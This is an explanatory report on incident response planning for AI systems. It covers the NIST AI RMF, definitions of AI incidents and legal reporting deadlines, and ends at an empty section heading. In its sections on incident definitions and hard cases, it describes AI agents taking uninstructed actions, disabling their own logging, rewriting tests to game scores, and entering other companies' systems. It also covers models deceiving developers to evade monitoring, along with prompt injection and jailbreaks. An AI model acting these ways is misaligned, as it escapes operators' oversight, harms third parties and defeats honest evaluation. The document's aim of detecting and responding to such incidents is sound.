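# Incident response planning for AI systems under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and the place of emergency freezes in it

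## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the force of its provisions

Incident response planning means deciding in advance how an organisation will notice a failure or an attack, limit the damage, restore service and inform the people affected. Computer security teams have done this for decades, but the practice is newer for AI systems. A central federal reference for it in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and develops technical standards. It is a non-regulatory agency, as the law firm Goodwin Procter notes in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026). The framework covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, and incidents take up a small part of it.

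An incident response plan can include an emergency freeze, a pre-authorised containment step that quickly halts some or all of an AI system's activity, preserves its state and stays in force until stated conditions hold. The term is a working label, not NIST's. The closest provision in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's numbered list of outcomes, is MANAGE 2.4, which covers mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use. The provision is one sentence long and sets no time limit and no conditions for switching the system back on.

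### How the framework is built

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop the framework. NIST drafted it over 18 months with more than 240 contributing organisations, according to the overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. In the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST describes it as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so the same text applies to a hospital with diagnostic software and a shop with a chatbot. The framework is for "AI actors", a term NIST takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the organisations and individuals who play an active part in an AI system's life cycle. These include the laboratory that trains a model and a firm that only rents the model and offers it to customers. NIST warns that the people in charge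 of one part of the process often lack full visibility or control over the other parts, which is a large part of why incidents in AI systems are hard to handle.

The Core has four functions. Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, 72 in all.

| Function | What an organisation does under it | Categories | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policy, roles and accountability | 6 | 19 | GOVERN 1.6: an inventory of AI systems |
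| Map | Establishes context and foreseeable impacts | 5 | 18 | MAP 3.5: processes for human oversight |
| Measure | Tests the system and monitors it in use | 4 | 22 | MEASURE 2.4: monitoring in production |
| Manage | Prioritises and treats risks, and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 | MANAGE 1.1: the decision whether to proceed |

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts X-rays by urgency. Under Map, staff write down what the software is for and which errors would hurt patients, then make an initial decision on whether to proceed. Under Measure, they check how often it misses a fracture, both before and after launch. Under Manage, they decide whether to reduce that risk, transfer it, accept it, or avoid it by not using the software. Govern supplies the policies and named people that the other three functions rely on. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then Map, but it permits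 any order after that and expects them to repeat the process.

The terms "risk tolerance" and "TEVV" recur throughout the Core. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an organisation is ready to bear to pursue its aims. Each organisation determines and documents its own under MAP 1.5, and under MEASURE 2.6 the risk left after all precautions must not exceed it. NIST supplies no number, so any threshold for stopping a system has to come from the organisation that runs it. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is the set of checks that engineers run on a system before and during use. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it does its job where people will rely on it.

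NIST also publishes a companion Playbook, which lists suggested actions for each subcategory. These suggestions are more concrete than the Core but no more binding. NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to their case.

### What "requirement" means in a voluntary framework

A subcategory describes a state of affairs. GOVERN 1.6, for example, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" and adds only that the organisation funds those mechanisms according to its priorities. It prescribes no method, deadline or standard of proof. NIST also says that the actions under the Core "do not constitute a checklist", and that some organisations may choose only some of the categories and subcategories.

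It is therefore a little loose to speak of what the framework "requires", though nearly everybody does. The defensible reading is that if an organisation claims an outcome, it needs some arrangement that makes the claim true. MANAGE 4.1 includes incident response among the things a monitoring plan covers, so a bank that claims to have achieved MANAGE 4.1 without an incident response plan has made a false claim. A bank that never adopted the framework does not violate it by lacking such a plan.

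The framework leaves companies wide discretion over incident response. One company could keep a list of telephone numbers, another could build an automatic cut-off that its engineers rehearse every quarter, and both could cite the same subcategory. Any enforceable requirement to do one rather than the other has to come from outside the framework.

### How the provisions acquire force

Contracts are the most direct way to make the framework binding. If a customer writes it into an agreement with a supplier, failure to follow it becomes a breach. The federal government has done this with other NIST publications. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites as precedents SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that contractors must implement under federal acquisition rules, and SP 800-161, on supply chain risk, which specific procurements require. The analogy is limited because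 SP 800-53 lists controls that an auditor can check, while the AI RMF lists outcomes. A clause that obliges a supplier to "follow the AI RMF" achieves fairly little unless it also specifies the evidence the supplier must produce, such as a written plan or the record of a drill.

Reputation and litigation may add some pressure to follow the framework. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a commentary on Mondaq, predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat another voluntary NIST document, the draft Cyber AI Profile, as a de facto benchmark of diligence. The prediction is not about the AI Risk Management Framework itself, and no court ruling supports it.

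State law is the remaining way to give the framework legal force, and Texas has gone furthest, with two separate measures. The first, *S.B. No. 1964*, requires the state's information resources department to write a code of ethics for state agencies and local governments that procure, develop, deploy or use AI. The code must include guidance that aligns with "AI RMF 1.0", and agencies and local governments ["shall adopt"](#) the code.

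The Texas Legislature lists six topics for the guidance, including human oversight and redress. The list does not name incident response, so incident planning is part of the guidance only through the alignment with NIST.

The second measure also applies to private companies. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain uses of AI and sets a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. The profile is a 2024 supplement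 that applies the AI RMF to systems that generate text, images and similar content.

This credit is narrow. Following the NIST framework makes a company's own review an acceptable way of finding a violation, but it does not excuse the violation. Most of the prohibitions also require intent, such as the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so a company will seldom need the defence for an ordinary malfunction. Where the defence does apply, a company that investigates its own incidents and keeps the records is in a better position than one that does not.

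The two Texas measures also differ in whether their references to NIST documents update automatically. S.B. 1964 names version 1.0, and a new edition from NIST will not by itself change that reference. Chapter 552 refers to whichever version of the profile is most recent.

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, offered a broader defence. A company could defend itself against the attorney general if it followed a recognised framework such as the AI RMF and also found and fixed the violation through user feedback, internal review or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The act never took effect. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the new duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) and Jones Walker's *The Colorado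 AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) both report that the replacement drops the defence.

Enforcement of the replacement is on hold too. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and a federal court order of April 2026 bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. According to Jones Walker, xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file that request, and the state had not adopted them by late October. The firm still advises clients to keep the programmes they built around NIST because they are sound governance, although companies no longer benefit from them under the statute.

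### The incident response cycle in SP 800-61r3

The AI RMF calls for plans to respond to incidents, recover from them and communicate about them, but it contains no step-by-step cycle for doing so. For that a planner turns to NIST's cybersecurity guidance, whose current edition is SP 800-61 Revision 3 of April 2025. There Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, arrange incident response under the six functions of another NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. (That framework also has a function called Govern, which is separate from Govern in the AI RMF.)

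Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation. An organisation sets its policy, identifies its systems and risks, and puts safeguards in place. It would do most of this even if no incident occurred. Detect, Respond and Recover are the incident response itself. In a ransomware attack, analysts notice the encrypted files and confirm an intrusion, the team isolates the infected machines and removes the intruder, and engineers restore the data from backups. Improvement continues throughout all six functions. If the analysts find on the first morning that a log was missing, they report it then so that someone can fix it during the recovery.

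The 2012 edition had a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Organisations drew lessons in the last phase and used them in the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and a separate team usually finished the job in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and an organisation that waits until the end to learn from an incident may meet the same attack again in the meantime. Nelson and colleagues do not insist on the new model, and recommend that each organisation use whichever cycle suits it best.

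Revision 3 covers only adverse cybersecurity events, so it leaves out many of the ways an AI system can fail without being attacked. It also no longer gives detailed instructions, because techniques change too fast for a single static publication. A planner who combines it with the AI RMF has a set of outcomes and a cycle, but still has to write the procedures.

### The revision under way, and the change of name

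Version 1.0 remains the current edition of the AI RMF. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says it is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. No public draft was known by late 2026, so a commercial guide to an "AI RMF 2.0" is not based on any published NIST text.

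The announced changes most obviously affect GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity. The incident provisions do not address any of the subjects on the White House's list, and their substance will probably survive, though their numbering may change. A plan that cites subcategories should specify the framework version.

The Action Plan also called on NIST to include AI incidents in existing response doctrine and practice. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which example incidents should motivate new guidance.

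MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the road map in NIST's report on the workshop. NIST plans to update SP 800-61 with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would fill the larger gap, but NIST has not yet committed to it, and the road map sets no deadline for either part. It also announced a separate document of voluntary principles for AI agents that act outside their assigned task during training and evaluation. In October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued similar guidance, with ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents overstep their operators' controls at those stages, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports.

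These newer documents use "SI" where readers would expect "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. Only the name changes, because the order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines SI as the technologies that the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence. The term may therefore cover a simple spam filter, and it does not have its usual meaning of a machine that surpasses human beings.

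MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies need not change what they issued before the order, so the AI RMF keeps its name for now. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Documents from before and after the order may therefore use different names for the same centre and the same technology.

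## What counts as an AI incident, and when it must be reported

An incident response plan takes effect when somebody decides that an incident has occurred, so its definition of an incident determines what it covers. The AI RMF's Core leaves that definition to the organisation. It uses the word in several subcategories, including MANAGE 4.3 on communicating "incidents and errors", but never defines it. Suppose a bank's plan covers only attacks on its systems, and its lending model starts turning down creditworthy applicants because the economy has changed since the model was trained. This isn't an attack, so the analyst who notices the problem has no procedure to follow and no designated contact.

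Many organisations lack a shared definition of an AI incident. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, listed this among the main problems his firm sees, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also discussed the need for consistent terms. Several definitions now exist, and they differ mainly in what makes an event an incident: an attack on the AI system, harm that the system causes, or an AI agent going beyond the limits its operator set.

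### Attack and harm

The oldest test comes from cybersecurity. Specialists ask whether an event threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning whether outsiders could read its information, alter it or put the system out of service. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between companies and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), adapted this test to AI in a January 2025 playbook. The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, "without lawful authority", puts any of these three properties in actual or imminent danger, whether for the AI system, for another system that it enables or creates, or for information stored on either. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the NIST workshop, adopted this as the working definition for a category called "AI Under Attack".

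CISA used a narrower definition at an earlier exercise. As SecurityWeek quotes it, an event counted only if it was significant enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention. The playbook dropped that condition, so it probably covers an attempted data theft that a filter stops at the last moment, because the danger was imminent. The exercise's definition would exclude that attempt because it didn't disrupt the system. An organisation that adopts the playbook's definition therefore needs its own severity scale, or minor attempts will overwhelm the team.

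The words "without lawful authority" are harder to apply, especially to AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Suppose a company gives an agent a password for its accounts database and the agent deletes the wrong records. The agent was authorised to access the database. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST's glossary definition of *security incident* partly solves this problem because it also covers violations of security or acceptable use policies. If the company has a written policy on what agents may delete, a breach of that policy is an incident even though the access was lawful.

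NIST's other working category is "Misuse or malfunction", or AI-induced incidents. Raunak and Cihon define one as an incident where the "development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm", excluding security compromises. The definition doesn't require an attacker. Their examples include help with a bioweapon, hallucinations (confident false output), flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and operational failures in critical infrastructure. They add that NIST may limit which harms count, for instance to those affecting national security and public safety.

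Organisations can classify the same event differently. Nelson notes that AI can serve as a deceiver, when an attacker uses it to write more convincing phishing messages, or as a force-multiplier, when it runs an attack campaign by itself. He excludes the deceiver from the working definition that NIST shares with the playbook because the AI system is not the victim. The company that receives the phishing message has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the company whose model wrote it has a case of misuse that it may never discover.

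In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, uses a single definition of an AI incident. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) defines one as an event "caused by undesirable or unexpected behavior of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to "immediate or potential harm to people or property". The cause may be intentional or not. This definition is wider than NIST's because it includes potential harm.

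Some evidence supports defining AI incidents this broadly. In 2021 In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. A plan that covered only attacks would have applied to about eight of them. The real share of attacks is probably higher, because the sample is old and a company can often keep the theft of a model out of the press.

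### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued voluntary practices for AI agents that define a type of incident requiring neither an attack nor harm. According to the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An agent that switches off its own logging would probably meet the definition even if it did nothing else.

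The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target. Their examples include unauthorised movements of physical machinery, messages to outside parties and financial transactions. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent's attempt to make a payment outside its task would plausibly be a near-miss if the payment software rejected it.

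An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent carries them out. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed because the attacker directed them. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The definition is meant to isolate cases in which the agent itself departed from its mandate.

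Responders use this distinction to decide what to investigate. After a prompt injection, they look for an attacker and for how the text got in. If the agent took an uninstructed action, there may be no attacker, so they have to examine the model and its training and check whether similar agents are doing the same thing.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga criticised the definition for excluding actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor. Another criticism is that the practices address organisations that train or evaluate agents, while the organisations that agents have broken into were doing neither. By the article's count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half of the incidents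 reached an outside party.

Mitiga sells threat detection and response for cloud systems, and the article recommends closer control of identities, credentials and logs in such systems, so its author has a commercial interest in the conclusion. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the evidence supports only the complaint about the audience, that victims need guidance of their own. The article's cases mainly involve agents that exceeded their limits without an attacker, which the October definition already includes. They provide little evidence about prompt injection.

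The agencies said they wrote the document for people who train and evaluate agents, adding only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Ordinary cybersecurity practice already covers prompt injection and break-ins to a victim's systems. The TechRadar article more or less treats break-ins this way, since it advises victims to report the event as an intrusion to CISA and law enforcement.

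The complaint is a strong one against a deployer whose incident plan uses only the October definition. Such a plan would leave out prompt injection, which may well be the most likely incident for a shop whose agent reads customers' emails.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five events. NIST and In-Q-Tel have classified a few of these events by name. The other classifications are interpretations of the definitions' wording.

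| Event | JCDC playbook | NIST's misuse or malfunction | In-Q-Tel | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit model drifts and refuses sound applicants | No | Yes, once it causes harm | Yes | No |
| A prompt injection makes an assistant leak customer data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A user jailbreaks a hosted model to get help with a crime | Disputed | Yes, if harm results | Yes | No |
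| An agent in training finds a shortcut to a high score, with no outside harm | No | Unclear | Only if harm was possible | Only if it breached a control |
| An agent under evaluation enters another company's system without instruction | No, for the developer | Yes, if harm results | Yes | Yes |

In-Q-Tel names data drift as a cause of incidents. The credit model's decisions get slightly worse each week as applicants come to differ from the people in the training data, so no "occurrence" can be tied to a particular day. The plan therefore needs a measured level at which drift becomes an incident, as well as a definition.

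A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. Raunak and Cihon classify criminal assistance as misuse. But McGregor (2026), who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs a public database of AI incidents, argues in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that it is a security incident when a hosted model fulfills a request it is not supposed to serve. On this view, the same criminal request would be a security incident at a company that forbids it and only misuse where a model has no guardrails. The label can affect who responds. A company that treats jailbreaks purely as a matter of content policy may leave out its security team, even though that team may be the one able to trace the account and find others like it.

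The shortcut in the fourth row is usually called reward hacking. Suppose a coding agent is scored on whether its program passes a set of tests, and it rewrites the tests. Raunak and Cihon list reward hacking among malfunctions, but their definition requires harm, and nobody outside the laboratory has been harmed here. Under the October definition, whether this case counts depends on whether the operator had an "explicit or implicit" rule against changing the tests. Almost any cheating breaks an implicit rule to do the task honestly, so much will depend on what a laboratory considers "significant".

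The JCDC's wording fits the last row least well, because the agent has jeopardised somebody else's system, one that the AI had not "enabled and/or created". The victim has had an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But if the developer has adopted only the playbook's definition, it has no AI incident to record, even though its own agent broke into the system.

McGregor advises naming the type of incident, such as an "AI security incident" or an "AI misuse incident", instead of just saying "AI incident". This fits well with a broad initial definition. A planner can use something like In-Q-Tel's wording to decide whether the plan applies, then add a type to decide who takes charge. A broad definition means more events to sort through, many of them trivial. For most organisations the extra work seems worthwhile, because a severity scale can deal with trivial events, while nobody will look at an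 event that the definition excluded.

### The planned division of SP 800-61

NIST's plan to update SP 800-61 follows its two working categories. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon described one workstream on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. In the workshop report, NIST IR 8621, the first became the planned Part A and the second became the possible Part B. MeriTalk reports that related guidance would cover incidents involving training and testing data, models, agents, supporting infrastructure and the supply chain.

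Part A can keep much the same approach but needs new material on topics such as model theft and poisoned training data. Part B has less existing material to draw on, because a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision.

Part B is also the harder part to agree on. McGregor observes that companies collaborate on security incidents to make their products more secure, but records of accidents and malfunctions also bear on product liability, which makes them "politically challenging" to collect. This may help explain why Part B is still only a possibility.

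Even if NIST writes both parts, two problems will remain. The misuse and malfunction workstream concentrates on harm "particularly to national security and public safety", so the drifting credit model could still lack guidance. Responders also often cannot tell at the start which part applies. If a medical assistant starts recommending dangerous doses, the cause could be an injected prompt (Part A) or a faulty update (Part B). Brennen notes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. Requiring responders to classify an incident before they act will delay urgent containment, so the first containment steps should be the same for both parts.

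### Incidents that start a legal clock

None of the definitions so far obliges anyone to report anything. Some statutes do, and the American ones use much narrower definitions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "critical safety incident" is any one of the following:

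1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

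"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

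These bars are high enough that none of the five hard cases is reportable as described. The theft of a model's weights does not count under the first item unless somebody gets hurt. The case of the agent that entered another company's system would become reportable if, for example, the intrusion led to an injury, or if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes.

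A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The enacted text counts the 15 days from discovery, although a California State Assembly analysis of the bill counts them from the incident itself. If a developer discovered an incident months later, a deadline counted from the incident would already have passed.

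The developer's report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of the model was involved. The full section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised annual summary. The Office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then meet California's reporting requirement by complying with it.

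New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports to contain the same four items as in California, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

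Accounts of the act differ on when the 72 hours begin. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. The announcement in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report whenever they reasonably believe one has occurred. If the 72 hours began only at a determination, a developer could postpone its deadline by investigating slowly. Counting from reasonable belief prevents this, and a cautious developer will plan to count from that earlier moment.

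The European Union's AI Act has the broadest legal definition here. Under Article 3, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that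 could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

Article 73 has little practical effect yet because the high-risk rules it depends on do not yet apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The credit model shows how the EU's approach differs from California's. If the model's drift leads to unlawful discrimination, the lender's supplier may have to report a serious incident in the EU from December 2027, even if nobody is injured and no agent is involved.

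Developers of general-purpose models face a separate duty under Article 55 if their models pose what the act calls systemic risk. They must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

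| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination, or reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
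| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

The United States has no general federal deadline for reporting AI incidents. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

### The dispute over short deadlines

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) expresses the industry's general worry about short deadlines. The Forum's members are large AI developers, which would bear many of the reporting duties.

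The Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that one laboratory can learn from another's jailbreak. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government body, given within a fixed period after a qualifying event, for the purpose of oversight. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the incident and recovering from it.

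The Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It does not give reasons in its slides, but two plausible ones are that engineers have to stop containing the incident to write to a regulator, and that an early account of the cause may be wrong.

In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature calls timely reporting "essential" for public authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks" to public safety. A warning sent only after an investigation has ended may be accurate, but it is little help to people who could have acted on it earlier.

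The two positions are closer than they look, because a first notice doesn't have to include a full analysis. California asks for a short statement that the developer can amend later, and the EU accepts an incomplete report. The Forum's warning is much weaker against a four-item form than it would be against a law that required a root-cause analysis within three days. Developers do need some analysis to decide whether an event qualifies, particularly under the fourth item in California's definition, which requires them to judge whether deceptive behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A plan can save time by naming in advance the person who makes that judgement.

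The Forum also warns against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. That seems right, because a laboratory could meet every deadline in the table while its agent was still running.

None of the four duties covers near-misses. The October practices recommend that organisations meet their legal obligations and then voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST's CAISSI and a centre at the NSA. The Forum's remaining concern, that sharing regimes may accidentally trigger reporting obligations, is partly justified in New York. A developer that writes up an event as a near-miss creates a dated record of what it knew. If the event turns out to have been a critical safety incident, that record may be evidence that the 72-hour reporting period had already begun.

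## What the framework asks an incident response plan to contain

The AI RMF has no chapter on incident response, and the phrase occurs in only one subcategory, MANAGE 4.1. The other parts of a plan are spread across the Core, where at least fourteen subcategories are directly relevant.

### The refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests in 10,000 sessions a day, or about seven a minute. In each session, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks the claim against the retailer's refund policy. It then pays the refund through the retailer's payment software, refuses it, or passes the case to a clerk. The agent runs on a language model that another company developed and hosts. The retailer wrote the agent's instructions and chose which of its systems the agent may operate, but it can't inspect the model's weights, and the supplier may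 update the model at any time.

The retailer is the deployer and the supplier is the developer. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns that two companies in this arrangement may measure risk differently, and that the developer may not disclose how it measured. For example, the supplier's tests might show that the model rarely produces offensive text, when the retailer wants to know how often its agent will pay the same refund twice.

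### Fourteen provisions

The middle column of the table paraphrases each subcategory. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what it would mean for the refund agent.

| Subcategory | Outcome | What the retailer's plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.7 | Safe processes for decommissioning and phasing out systems | A procedure for retiring the agent and handing over its open cases |
| GOVERN 2.1 | Documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication | A contact list with names, deputies and duties |
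| GOVERN 2.3 | Executive leadership takes responsibility for risk decisions | An executive who answers for the decision to run the agent |
| GOVERN 4.3 | Practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information | A definition of an incident, and a way for clerks to report one |
| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems | Arrangements for a fault or outage at the model's supplier |
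| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in production | Live figures on payments and refusals |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, risk within tolerance, and the ability to fail safely | A test that the agent stops paying when a component fails |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Regular tracking of existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | A list of risks that staff update from live results |
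| MEASURE 3.3 | Ways for users to report problems and appeal outcomes, with the results feeding into metrics | A complaints channel and an appeal to a person |
| MANAGE 1.3 | Planned responses to high-priority risks | Written steps for foreseen failures, such as double payments |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Procedures for previously unknown risks | General steps that work before anyone knows the cause |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system | A way to cut off the agent, and people who may use it |
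| MANAGE 4.1 | A monitoring plan that includes incident response, recovery, appeal, override and change management | A single document that links the other items |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Communication of incidents and errors, with documented processes | Messages to affected customers, and an incident log |

Most of the Govern provisions are about people, and a small company could meet them with a few pages. The Measure provisions take more engineering. MEASURE 2.6 is the most demanding because it requires a system to be able to fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". For example, an AI agent that handles refunds should pass an unfamiliar kind of order to a clerk instead of guessing.

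### Foreseen and unforeseen failures

MANAGE 1.3 covers risks the organisation has already identified and rated as high priority. The retailer can foresee that its agent might pay a refund twice or follow instructions a fraudster hid in an email, so it can write the response steps for each case in advance. The *Manage* chapter of NIST's Playbook suggests naming the teams that will respond and the resources they need. It also suggests giving priority to physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance and harm to people, and keeping the documents in a secure repository that the relevant staff can open. Keeping a copy elsewhere is also sensible, since an incident could make the repository inaccessible.

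MANAGE 2.3 is harder to satisfy because it covers risks that nobody has identified, so no one can write specific steps for them. An organisation can still prepare a way to detect problems and a response that doesn't depend on their cause. NIST's suggested actions fit this reading. They include monitoring the system continually, checking its components for drift, collecting reports of harm, and regularly reviewing response plans. They also include verifying that staff can deactivate the system and that contingency processes exist if it is mission-critical.

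A written plan is most likely to fall short on verification. A retailer may have a switch for stopping the refund agent but never have tested it. During an incident, its engineers could then discover that the switch blocks new sessions but leaves hundreds of open ones running.

The Playbook also advises organizations, under several subcategories, to "decommission" systems that exceed risk tolerances. NIST uses the word loosely, and under MANAGE 2.4 it mentions both temporary and permanent decommissioning. Permanent decommissioning can be too blunt a response to an incident, since an agent that exceeds the retailer's tolerance on Tuesday because of a faulty update may be usable on Thursday. A plan should separate the two, because a temporary stop needs conditions for restarting and a permanent one needs a replacement.

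### Taking a system out of operation

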